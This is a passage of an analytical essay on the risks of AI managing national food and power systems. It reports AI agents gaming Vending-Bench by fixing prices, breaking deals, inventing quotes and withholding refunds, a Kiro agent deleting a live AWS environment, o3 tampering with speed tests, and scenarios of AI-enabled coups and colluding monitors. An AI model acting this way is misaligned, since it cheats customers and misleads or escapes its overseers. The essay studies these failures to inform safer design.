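Andon Labs also compares models in a simulation called Vending-Bench 2. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, an agent runs a vending business for a simulated year and must deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers demanding refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives final balances of $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. Andon Labs has calculated that a good strategy could make roughly $63,000 in a year, about eight times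 Claude's balance.

Scores have risen since then. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported in August that Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182. This figure may not be directly comparable with the earlier ones, because three models ran competing machines in that test and could email one another.

In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version, AI agents run a very small market. The agents soon began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 such agreements across all the runs, compared with two for GPT and one for the third model, Kimi. Opus 5 also invented rival quotes when negotiating with suppliers, and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs.

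The final balance does not record any of this as a failure, and an unpaid refund raises it. A model can behave better and still score lower. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than earlier models and that the testers found no deception, but that it made less money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that a later model returned to deceptive negotiation and formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs of other simulations. A government that chose a food distribution system by its cost savings might therefore choose one that cheated suppliers, and test results for one version might not hold for the next.

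### The AWS disruption of December 2025

An AI agent also played a part in a small but real infrastructure failure at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. Amazon and the press disagree about the cause.

The press account comes from the *Financial Times*, which spoke to four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises it. Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS reportedly gave the agent the same permissions as the engineer using it, and the engineer did not need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require. Employees also described a second incident involving a different AI tool.

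Amazon blames user error, specifically a badly configured role that gave too much access. It argues that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual change. It says the disruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer inquired about it. Amazon denies that a second event affected AWS. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

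Both accounts can be true, because an agent can choose a destructive step that a person has given it permission to take. A human with the same permissions could have done the same damage, as Amazon says, but an engineer with a small problem to fix might well have hesitated before deleting the whole environment. Organisations rely on that hesitation without writing it into their access rules, and they may not notice that they have lost it when an agent takes over.

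A similar dispute followed in March 2026 over failures of Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) relays press reports that internal documents first cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that someone removed the reference before the meeting to discuss them. Amazon replies that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In the one that did involve AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Even on Amazon's account, an AI tool that only gave advice contributed to a failure.

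### Why a good average is not enough

Control of an economy means achieving goals reliably, and small error rates add up over a long job. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and a job has 100 steps. If errors are independent of one another and nobody corrects them, the chance of a faultless job is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will make at least one mistake in about 63 out of 100 jobs that are 100 steps long. At 99.9 per cent per step, it has about a 90 per cent chance of finishing such a job without a mistake. To raise that chance to 99 per cent, it would need to get about 99.99 per cent of steps right.

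Error correction changes these figures a great deal. If a checker catches nine out of ten errors in time, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from one step in 100 to one in 1,000, which again gives a 90 per cent chance of success. This may be why the required checks helped Claudius so much. But a checker that makes the same mistakes as the agent, as the AI chief executive often did, will catch far fewer errors.

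Similar arithmetic applies to a common measure of AI ability, the length of task that a model completes half of the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Suppose a model completes half of its ten-hour tasks and has the same chance of going wrong in every hour's worth of work. It would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 3.2 hours, and 99 per cent of the time on tasks of just under nine minutes. It would still fail about one in every 15 one-hour tasks. Real models won't follow this formula exactly, since some tasks are harder than others of the same length, but a model that completes long tasks half of the time can still be limited to short ones at the reliability a power grid needs.

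Electricity dispatch also runs continuously. An AI that sent one order to each of the ten regions every five minutes would send 2,880 a day. At 99 per cent accuracy, about 29 of those would be wrong, and at 99.99 per cent, one would be wrong every three or four days. Most wrong orders would probably do little harm, and grid engineers could correct many of them. A fair comparison would also have to count human controllers' mistakes. Even at the same error rate, a system that occasionally blacks out a city is much worse than one that makes only small errors.

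Rare disasters are also hard to find by testing. Vending-Bench 2 averages five runs, and a system that went bankrupt in 45 per cent of runs would still have about a 5 per cent chance of surviving all five. To rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need about 300 runs without a failure. For a rate above one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000. A government could simulate 3,000 winters, but the simulation would contain only the problems its designers had thought of. Anthropic gives this as part of its reason for opening a real shop, where customers kept doing things nobody had planned for.

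## What if its goals or data are wrong, or a few people capture it?

Longer trials would catch more breakdowns, but a system that carries out every instruction correctly can still ruin a country's food supply if its goal or data are wrong, or if a small group controls it.

### When a target replaces the aim

A government can't check every day whether a whole country is well fed, so to improve a food system it has to pick something it can count. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down when policymakers rely on them for control. This is known as Goodhart's law, and it is usually shortened to say that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

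Suppose one of the ten regions has 100 lorries, and the government rewards the AI for tonnes of food delivered. This seems sensible because, when people planned the deliveries, weeks with more tonnes delivered also had fewer empty shelves.

Suppose an AI that assigns food lorries is rewarded for the total tonnes they deliver. A lorry can deliver 80 tonnes a day on short trips round the city, but only 20 tonnes a day to remote villages. The old planners sent 60 lorries round the city and 40 to the villages. These delivered 4,800 tonnes a day to the city and 800 to the villages, 5,600 in all, and everyone had enough. The AI sends all 100 lorries round the city and delivers 8,000 tonnes. Its score rises by 43 per cent, but the villages get nothing, and 3,200 tonnes a day that nobody needs pile up in the city. Total tonnage had been a good measure of whether people had enough food only because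 the planners sent food where it was needed, and the reward gave the AI no reason to keep doing that.

Any competent designer would spot this and cap deliveries at what each place can use. The villages then get their lorries back. But a lorry carries perhaps 5 tonnes of bread or 20 of potatoes, so the AI sends potatoes. The designer specifies a mix of foods, and the AI starts sending food that is about to expire, because once it spoils there is room for another delivery. Each repair fixes a problem that somebody has noticed, and they can only notice it from something other than the tonnage, such as complaints from the villages.

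A human planner paid the same bonus could use the same tricks, as Wells Fargo's staff allegedly did when they opened fake accounts. But the planner has to face the villagers and has limited time to look for loopholes. A program that compares millions of schedules will find more loopholes. A government that upgrades the software but keeps the old target could therefore make the food supply worse.

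AI models already exploit flawed targets. METR, an organisation that tests them, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks. For example, when it had to make a program run faster, it sometimes interfered with how the test measured speed. On a larger set of software tasks, it cheated in under 1 per cent of attempts. METR thought the difference was partly because o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks but not in the others. That is discouraging for an economy run by AI, since a government can hardly keep a target secret from the system it has told to meet it.

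These figures come from one older model on programming tasks, so we can't use them to estimate how often a current model would cheat at food distribution. The vending-machine tests are closer to that job. In those tests Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, kept its balance up partly by not paying refunds. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that their AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on real systems.

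### Old figures and China's famine

A good target doesn't help much if the data are wrong, and a central plan applies the same wrong data to everyone. China's Great Famine of 1959–61, which killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, is the worst example. By the late 1950s the Chinese state controlled food production and distribution. It had banned private grain stores and stopped peasants from moving to places with more food.

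Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961*, studied 19 provinces with 77 per cent of the population. They found that even after the poor harvest of 1959, once the government had taken its share, the countryside had about 2,329 calories a day for each person, almost three times the 804 that they estimate people needed, on average, to stay alive. So the food must have been very unevenly distributed. During the famine, death rates were higher in provinces that grew more grain per head, a pattern they did not find in other years.

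They attribute this to how the government set grain quotas. Officials fixed each area's quota in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from productive areas. Verifying a harvest often took more than a year, so in practice the quotas relied on figures at least two years old. If the harvest then failed, the area still owed the same amount.

Meng and colleagues illustrate this with two farming regions and a city, each needing 100 tonnes of food to survive. The government expects a poor harvest one year in five and sets fixed quotas that would give all three the same amount on average.

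| | Normal harvest | Poor harvest | Quota | Left in a normal year | Left in a poor year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 250 | 200 | 106 | 144 | 94 |
| Region B | 170 | 136 | 29 | 141 | 107 |
| City | 0 | 0 | receives 134 | 134 | 134 |

In a poor year, Region A starves even though it is the better farming region, because its harvest falls by 50 tonnes, Region B's falls by only 34, and neither quota changes. Yet the country still has 336 tonnes, or 112 for each of the three places if somebody can redraw the plan in time.

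To test the explanation on real provinces, the researchers estimated the harvest the government would have expected and subtracted the actual harvest. Where the shortfall was larger, the countryside kept less food and more people died. They calculate that the rigid quotas account for 32 to 43 per cent of the famine deaths.

That leaves more than half of the deaths to other causes, including the political zeal of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialise the country rapidly. The percentages come from what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Official figures from the period are unreliable, so they had to reconstruct harvests from weather, land and population. Their method can't separate the effect of taking too much grain from the effect of sending relief too late. They don't claim that fixed quotas always lead to famine. China kept much the same system afterwards but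 cut the share it took from almost 30 per cent of production in 1960 to about 10 per cent by 1965, and had no further famine.

An AI with satellite images and daily records from grain stores might have detected the bad harvest within weeks. This is an advantage, because delay was a large part of the problem. But the quotas were rigid partly because local leaders misreported harvests, sometimes understating them to keep grain for themselves or their neighbours and sometimes overstating them to win promotion. A quota that did not depend on their latest report gave them less reason to lie. An AI that adjusted every delivery to what each region reported would be more flexible than China's planners, but it would also give the regions more to gain from false reports. To get this flexibility without encouraging false reports, the government would need data that local officials could not alter.

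Even good data might not have been enough. In July 1959 Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, told a party meeting that he feared a possible famine. The other leaders could have reduced that autumn's quotas, but many did not believe production had fallen. The government began a systematic response only in the summer of 1960, after a large proportion of the victims had died.

### One wrong rule for a whole country

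Australia's Robodebt scheme also applied one mistake to the whole country, though its data were more recent and no famine followed. From 2015, it tried to recover supposed overpayments by automatically comparing the income welfare recipients had reported with tax office records. Recipients reported their income each fortnight, but the tax figures covered longer periods, often a whole year, so the system spread the yearly total evenly over 26 fortnights.

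A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then return to her course and claim benefits while earning nothing. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. She appears to have hidden A$1,000 of income each time she claimed, so the system calculates that she owes money. An expert who reported to the public inquiry explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the method assumed stable earnings throughout the year, which is unlikely for students and for many people without standard full-time hours.

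Before Robodebt, an official might have checked with an employer before accusing anybody. Under the scheme, the department did nothing to investigate discrepancies before demanding explanations, according to the inquiry's report, quoted in JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). People had to prove that they owed nothing, and some undoubtedly paid because they couldn't prove it. AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* reports that the scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

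The scheme did not require artificial intelligence. The faulty step was a division that a clerk could do on paper, though not for hundreds of thousands of people. At its peak in 2017, the scheme sent 20,000 notices a week, according to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that people should have a clear way to challenge automated decisions and that departments should publish their rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. It also proposed a body with the power to monitor and audit such systems. These measures would help people outside a department find mistakes.

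In Robodebt's case, though, outsiders found the mistake early. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government kept using averaged income as the sole basis for debts until November 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. Its head, Catherine Holmes, wrote of a rushed introduction and of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of legal basis. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, also quotes her finding that the ombudsman, the appeals tribunal and two other watchdogs did not present "any hindrance" to the scheme. An audit body might do no better if ministers could ignore it. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that later reforms protect individual rights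 better but do little about the structural causes.

By the definition used here, Robodebt was partly recoverable. The government cut the averaged debts to zero and settled a class action, so people could get their money back. But refunds can't reverse deaths, which Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* lists among the harms the inquiry found, alongside hardship and distress.

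### Who controls the system

Ministers wanted Robodebt to save money. Someone who controlled a country's food and electricity could use them to stay in power.

Daron Acemoglu argued against AI planning in a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate. Even if an AI could do all the calculation and data collection that markets now do, which he calls "a very big if", he would still worry about giving so much power to one authority. His example is the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. He writes that Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain from the region as he could.

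Meng and colleagues suggest that rigid quotas may have contributed to the same famine, because death rates there too seem to have been higher in productive regions. They leave this to future research, and both explanations could be partly true. The difference matters for AI because a better-informed system would have taken less grain if Soviet planners were misled by outdated figures, but would have helped Stalin find the remaining grain if he knew they were taking too much.

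Acemoglu applies the point to companies as well, noting that a few large firms lead AI development and that many people may come to get their information from the same model. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how such economic control could turn into political power. In his scenario, governments relax regulation for leading AI companies because they want growth and fear losing to China. The companies then buy energy suppliers, chip makers and other firms, and raise prices for customers who have reorganised their work around AI and cannot easily go back.

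Once enough of the economy depends on these companies, they can punish an opponent by cutting off access to their AI. They could cut off a whole country, which would amount to a national strike. They could also punish a firm less openly by giving it an AI agent that works slightly badly, which the firm would find hard to prove. As people lose their jobs, governments would collect less income tax and depend more on the AI companies for revenue. The companies could then demand a say in how governments spend it.

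Carvalho also thinks AI could weaken an older protection, the threat of unrest. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites accepted democracy and welfare states partly because they feared that unrest would endanger them and stop production, since factories couldn't run without workers. If machines can do the work, a strike is much less of a threat.

He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome. He accepts that companies would have much less market power if advanced AI became cheap enough for small organisations to run, but he thinks some danger would remain because large firms could still dominate the applications people use. The loss of workers' bargaining power doesn't depend on how many AI companies there are.

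A national economic system would shorten Carvalho's path to power. No company would need to buy up the energy and freight industries, because the government would already have put them under one system. A faction would only have to gain control of that system.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group might use AI to seize power. It focuses mainly on AI in armed forces, governments and AI companies, but its reasoning also applies to infrastructure. People who seize power have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep offices running, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. AI could do their jobs without refusing. The paper describes three ways AI could enable a coup. Leaders might openly replace people with AI systems loyal to them. Somebody might build a secret loyalty into a system that appears to serve everyone. Or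 a few people might have sole access to AI much more capable than anyone else's, and use it to plan and carry out the takeover.

A perfectly obedient system does not remove this danger and may increase it. Suppose a minister in the ten regions wants to halve food deliveries to an opposition region before an election. If people plan the deliveries, he has to tell dozens of them. Some will object, one may phone a journalist, and drivers may deliver the food anyway. He needs only the authority to change a setting if an obedient AI does the planning. The region then goes hungry, and tests for errors find nothing because the AI carried out the order exactly.

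A safer system would obey some orders and refuse others, but somebody has to decide which. If the AI refuses whatever it judges to be illegitimate, it might also refuse a lawful order to change its goals, and people would have lost control in another way. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers write rules forbidding AI systems to help with coups, apply them even to the most senior officials, and test for hidden loyalties. They also want several independent bodies to share access to powerful systems and oversight of them. In the ten regions, for example, a court or the affected region could have to approve any large cut in that region's food, so that the AI never has to judge the minister's motives. Separate regional systems would also mean the minister had to win over more people. A determined government could still change the law or replace the judges, but it would have to do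 so in public.

### When the system finds errors sooner

Defenders of AI management can fairly reply that people make all these mistakes too. Officials designed Robodebt, and a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down* blames human misjudgement about what the machine could do, not the machine. Markets don't guarantee that everyone eats either. Meng and colleagues cite Amartya Sen's finding that rural wage workers died in the Bengal famine of 1943 partly because they could not afford food from regions with a surplus. An AI that monitored every warehouse might have detected the growing hunger in either Bengal or China and moved grain before people starved.

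The speed of correction can matter more than the number of mistakes. Suppose each of ten regional food offices adopts one seriously bad rule every ten years and takes 12 months to correct it. On average, one region adopts a bad rule each year, causing 12 region-months of harm. A national AI that makes serious mistakes as rarely as one office will also adopt a bad rule once every ten years, but the rule will apply to all ten regions.

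- If somebody corrects it within a month, the harm is 10 region-months per decade, or one a year. The AI does 12 times better than the offices.
- If the correction takes 12 months, the average harm is the same as with the offices.
- If it takes 35 months, roughly the time between the end of 2016 and the change to Robodebt, the harm is 35 region-months a year, almost three times as much.

These averages also flatter the AI, because when all ten regions suffer at once no neighbour can send help.

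So the reply holds when a mistake shows up in data that the system is not trying to improve, somebody with authority acts on the warning, and the correction takes effect before stocks run out. An AI that forecasts demand for bread could easily meet these conditions, since unsold loaves and empty shelves reveal its mistakes by the evening and a baker can change the next day's order. The tonnage-maximising food system fails the first condition, because the figure it reports rises as the villages go hungry. Robodebt failed the second, because those in charge had reasons to ignore the warnings they received. They would have had the same reasons to ignore an AI that flagged the fault in 2016.

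The reply is weakest when a few people have captured the system. An AI might detect within hours that an opposition region was getting half its usual food, but its reports might go only to the minister who ordered the cut. Faster detection would protect the region only if the same figures also reached people the minister cannot dismiss, and those people had some way to restore the food supply.

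## How does one fault spread, and do separate systems contain it?

A national system can spread a fault to all ten regions at once by sending them the same faulty order. A fault can also spread from one job to the next, because power, freight and food depend on one another.

### Tight coupling and cascades

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied chains like this in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He called a system tightly coupled if its steps must follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack and few substitutes. In a loosely coupled system, people can wait, change the order of the work or find another supplier. Electricity is tightly coupled because supply has to match demand every second. Food distribution is looser, as long as shops and warehouses hold several days of stock.

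Perrow also wrote about complexity, by which he meant that a system's parts affect one another in ways its designers did not foresee and its operators can't easily see. He argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff are. Two or three small faults will combine unexpectedly, and nobody will have time to work out what is happening.

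He also thought such systems were hard to organise, because tight coupling requires central control, so that everyone responds at once and in the same way, while complexity requires local control, so that the people nearest the fault can investigate and improvise. An AI might ease this conflict, since it could respond everywhere immediately and still examine each local fault. But it could also make a loosely coupled system tightly coupled. Suppose an AI running a national food system predicts sales well enough to cut shops' stocks from five days to one. Less food goes to waste, but if deliveries stop for two days, the shops run out of food, whereas the old stocks would have lasted.

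"Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks", a 2010 *Nature* paper by Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues, showed how abruptly such a chain can end in collapse. The idea came from the Italian blackout of 2003, in which failing power stations disabled parts of a communication network, and the loss of communications brought down more power stations.

The model has two networks of equal size, which we can think of as power stations and control computers. Each station is paired with one computer, and neither works without the other. Some stations fail at random, so their computers fail too. This breaks the computer network into pieces, and any computer cut off from the main piece also stops. The stations paired with those computers then stop, and so on until the failures die out or nothing is left.

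For large networks with randomly placed links, the outcome follows from a short equation. Let p be the share of stations that survive the first fault, k the average number of links each node has within its own network, and S the share still working at the end. The chance that none of a node's links lead to the surviving main piece is e^(−kS). A single network with no partner therefore ends with

S = p(1 − e^(−kS)).

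With two interdependent networks, a station and its computer must each have a link to the main piece of their own network, which squares the bracket:

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))².

With four links per node, the equations give these results:

| Stations lost in the first fault | Still working, single network | Still working, interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
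| 60% | 26% | 0% |

As stations fail, the interdependent networks at first do only somewhat worse than the single network. Then losing another 1 per cent of stations brings down everything still working. More than a third of the system works until just before this collapse, so its performance gives little warning. The single network shrinks gradually and keeps a connected core until it has lost 75 per cent of its stations.

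The exact percentages don't apply to any real country, because real grids aren't random and a power station doesn't necessarily stop the moment it loses a computer. In a follow-up paper the same year, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin found that the collapse becomes gradual if enough nodes can work without a partner, as a cold store can if it has a diesel generator and a week of fuel. These results suggest that modest local backups can make a large difference.

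### AWS, October 2025

Two months before the incident with the Kiro coding agent, a larger failure at AWS passed through several layers of automation, as AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services rely on. Programs find it by looking up its address in DNS, the internet's directory. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for what the directory should list, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, carry out the plans. AWS ran the copies independently in separate groups of data centres so that one could fail without stopping the others.

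Shortly before midnight on 19 October, Pacific time, the following happened in the company's Northern Virginia region:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, and then ran into long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. A second Enactor applied the latest one and began deleting old plans.
3. The delayed Enactor, whose check was now out of date, overwrote the latest plan with its old one.
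4. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now the one in use, and the database's directory entry became blank.

The deletion also stopped every Enactor from making further updates, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They restored the directory after two hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption continued for almost 12 more hours.

AWS rents out servers through EC2, which uses DynamoDB to keep track of its physical machines. A machine that missed its regular check-in could not take new work. When DynamoDB came back, EC2 tried to check in so many machines at once that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers held back new requests, restarted parts of the system and got servers starting again by about 5:30 a.m.

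By then a backlog of network settings had built up, so some new servers had no working connections. This disrupted the load balancers, which spread traffic among servers. Automatic health checks failed on healthy machines, and the automation took good capacity out of service. Engineers eventually switched that response off. Heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that, outside Amazon, the messaging service Signal was down for hours.

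The three Enactors protected against a broken machine or a power cut. But they all used the same plans and code, so they did not protect against a flaw in either. This was a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a component, model, supplier or error.

The boundaries between AWS's systems contained only part of the failure. Servers that were already running kept running, and customers with copies of their data in other AWS regions could use those copies. But customers of AWS's data warehouse in every region temporarily lost one way of logging in, because a defect sent each login to Virginia for checking. AWS's support site switched to another region as designed, but it then received invalid account data and locked out legitimate users. A government that divided its system into ten could easily overlook a dependency of this kind until it caused a failure.

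### The Iberian blackout, April 2025

On 28 April 2025 all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity. The blackout also halted trains and cut internet and telephone connections (Euronews, 2026). A panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, concluded that many factors combined to cause the blackout (ENTSO-E, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, 2026).

The main trouble was high voltage. Grid operators can lower voltage with equipment that absorbs reactive power, a back-and-forth flow of energy that supports voltage without doing useful work. Spain absorbed too little of it that day, according to ENTSO-E's media briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). Wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Some conventional power stations absorbed less than the rules required. Staff switched the grid's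 own absorbing equipment by hand, and only about 58 per cent of it was connected just before the collapse. Spain also allowed its main lines to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin below the voltage at which generators disconnect to protect themselves.

Shortly after noon, power on the European grid began to swing back and forth. Spanish and French operators followed their agreed procedure, switching on extra lines and reducing the flow to France. This stopped the swings but also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines push voltage up. The cascade began about ten minutes later.

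| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer in Granada disconnects, and the grid loses 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants in Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
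| 12:33:24 | The Iberian grid collapses completely |

Every plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and drove more plants off the grid. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that Spain had lost 2.5 gigawatts by 12:33:18. Six seconds later, Spain and Portugal had lost all of their demand, about 31.5 gigawatts based on figures in Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025). Planners had checked beforehand that the grid met the usual standard of surviving the loss of any one component, and had found no problem. Both countries had an automatic defence that cuts off some customers when the grid is short of power. It operated, but it could not stop a collapse driven by high voltage.

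Portugal had its own grid operator and a stricter voltage limit than Spain, and none of its generators had disconnected before 12:33:18. It still lost power because of a fault that started in Spain. Separate management did not protect Portugal while the two grids stayed physically connected. At the French border, protective devices disconnected the lines to Spain. Only a small area of France lost power briefly, and there was no noticeable effect on the rest of Europe.

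This left Spain's neighbours able to help. Most power stations need outside electricity to start, so a completely dead grid has to begin with the few that can start by themselves, a process called a black start. France re-energised a line to Spain at 12:44, 11 minutes after the collapse, and Morocco followed at 13:04 (all times from ENTSO-E, 2025). Meanwhile, several Spanish hydroelectric plants began black starts. Portugal had only two plants that could do this, and after failed early attempts they succeeded at 16:11 and 17:26. A line from Spain began to help at 18:36. Portugal's transmission grid was complete again at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00. ENTSO-E's *Iberian black out* (2025) credits the French and Moroccan grid companies with supporting the recovery.

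The same links between countries can therefore spread a fault or bring help, and much depends on whether they disconnect in time. This suggests that the ten regions should have electrical connections that disconnect automatically and control systems that can run alone afterwards. If one AI dispatched power in all ten and its software failed, a neighbouring region might have plenty of working power stations but no way to direct them.

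In the blackout, staff could not switch on the remaining equipment fast enough, so the event doesn't support a simple preference for human control. The panel recommends that generators respond to voltage automatically. But this automation can run in each power station and respond to the voltage there, without commands from a national system.

### One system or ten?

Suppose ten regions can either share one AI system or each run their own. Any one system has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, and each failure lasts a year, which is far too long for most failures but keeps the sums simple. The shared system then loses an average of 0.1 region-years annually (1 per cent of ten). The ten separate systems lose 0.01 each, which also comes to 0.1, so the average loss alone gives no reason to pay for ten systems.

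The pattern of failures is quite different, though.

| Arrangement | Years in which some region fails | Total stop, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One shared system | 1% | once in 100 years |
| Ten independent systems | 9.6% | once in 10²⁰ years |
| Ten systems, with 10% of each one's failures shared by all | 8.7% | once in 1,000 years |

If ten independent systems each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the chance that none fails is 0.99 to the tenth power, or 90.4 per cent, so at least one region has a failure in 9.6 per cent of years. Politicians would face a regional failure about once a decade, and might well hear that a neighbouring country's national system had run for 40 years without one. The chance of all ten failing in the same year by coincidence is 0.01 to the tenth power, or once in a hundred billion billion years, which is too rare to be believable for any real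 set of systems.

The last row is more realistic. Each system still has a 1 per cent chance of failing, but a tenth of that risk, 0.1 per cent a year, comes from causes that hit all ten together, such as a faulty update or a shared supplier. Total stops then happen once in 1,000 years, a tenth as often as with the shared system but far more often than with independent ones. If half of the failures have a common cause, a total stop happens once in 200 years.

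In this simple model, the rate of total stops is the failure rate multiplied by the common-cause share, ignoring the negligible chance that all the systems fail independently at the same time. A government could halve that rate by making every system twice as reliable or by removing half of the common causes. The first would probably be easier to measure, because each system's failures are on record, while a common cause may remain unknown until it causes a failure.

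Small systems could also be less reliable, since a poor region may not be able to afford the best engineers. If each of the ten had a 2 per cent chance of failing, the average loss would double to 0.2 region-years. But if a tenth of each system's failures were shared by all ten, total stops would come once in 500 years, a fifth as often as with the single system. The country would have fewer total stops but more regional failures. That is a good trade if nine working regions can feed the tenth, because most regional failures would then do limited harm.

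Help between regions also needs limits. If each region can supply 15 per cent more than usual, the other nine can cover one failed region. When two fail, the remaining eight would have to supply 25 per cent more, and if they are forced to try, they may all break down. With ten independent systems, two or more regions fail in the same year about once in 234 years, so unlimited help would cause total stops more often than the common-cause faults in the table. The regions need to be able to ration what they send and, as a last resort, stop sending, much as happened when the lines to France disconnected.

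### Ten copies of one model

Ten regions that buy their systems separately might still end up with the same AI. "Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" (2021), by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, models this kind of convergence with two employers who rank the same job applicants. Each can use a shared algorithm or its own staff, who are less accurate but make their mistakes independently. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under some conditions, each employer does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two together hire worse people than if both had relied on staff. When both use the algorithm, the employer who chooses second works from the same list with the same errors, whereas an independent ranking might have identified a good applicant whom the first had overlooked.

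Their result is about hiring and doesn't involve breakdowns, but the regions would face a similar choice. Suppose the best dispatch model gives a dangerous order on 1 in 100 unusual days, and ten rival models each do so on 2 in 100. Every region has good reason to buy the best one. If they all do, all ten regions will get a dangerous order together on 1 in 100 unusual days. If each bought a different rival and the models' errors were independent, there would be twice as many dangerous orders in total, but the chance of all ten regions getting one on the same day would be negligible. No region can make this trade alone, because it would get more dangerous orders itself while the benefit went mainly to the country.

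Finance may already be partly exposed to faults in shared models. In *The Agentic Regulator*, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) write that financial firms depend heavily on a limited set of outside models, which makes both the firms and any regulators who use those models more vulnerable to attack. They propose several independent layers of oversight, built from different components. Systems can also share a component other than the model. The UAE's ministries, for example, can choose among models but reach them through a single gateway.

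The same reasoning applies to AI systems that check one another. If three reviewers each miss one dangerous order in ten, and their misses are unrelated, only one dangerous order in 1,000 gets past all three. If the reviewers are copies that miss the same orders, one in ten still gets through, because the second and third catch nothing that the first missed. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes several layers of protection for networks of AI agents and explicitly requires that the layers fail in largely unrelated ways.

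Shared systems can be easier to secure. Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, suggests that if many different computer systems come to rely on a common AI layer, securing all of them may partly become a matter of securing and updating that layer. Ten regions with ten old freight programs must find and repair ten sets of flaws, and the poorest region may never do so. A common model would let one repair protect every region, but it would also expose them all to any undiscovered flaw, so the benefit depends on defenders finding flaws before attackers exploit them or they cause accidents.

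Barak, who is affiliated with Harvard and OpenAI, is also less worried than many about copies conspiring. He writes that when current models misbehave, they usually do so in ways connected to their assigned task, not in pursuit of a secret goal. He therefore expects that a model can usefully monitor another of the same kind, and that more monitoring will catch more failures, though he can't rule out that future models will collude. Even if he is right about collusion, extra monitors won't catch mistakes that all of them make, so a region that wanted an independent check on its power grid would still do better with a different model, different data or an experienced engineer.

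### Fragmentation as a limit on power

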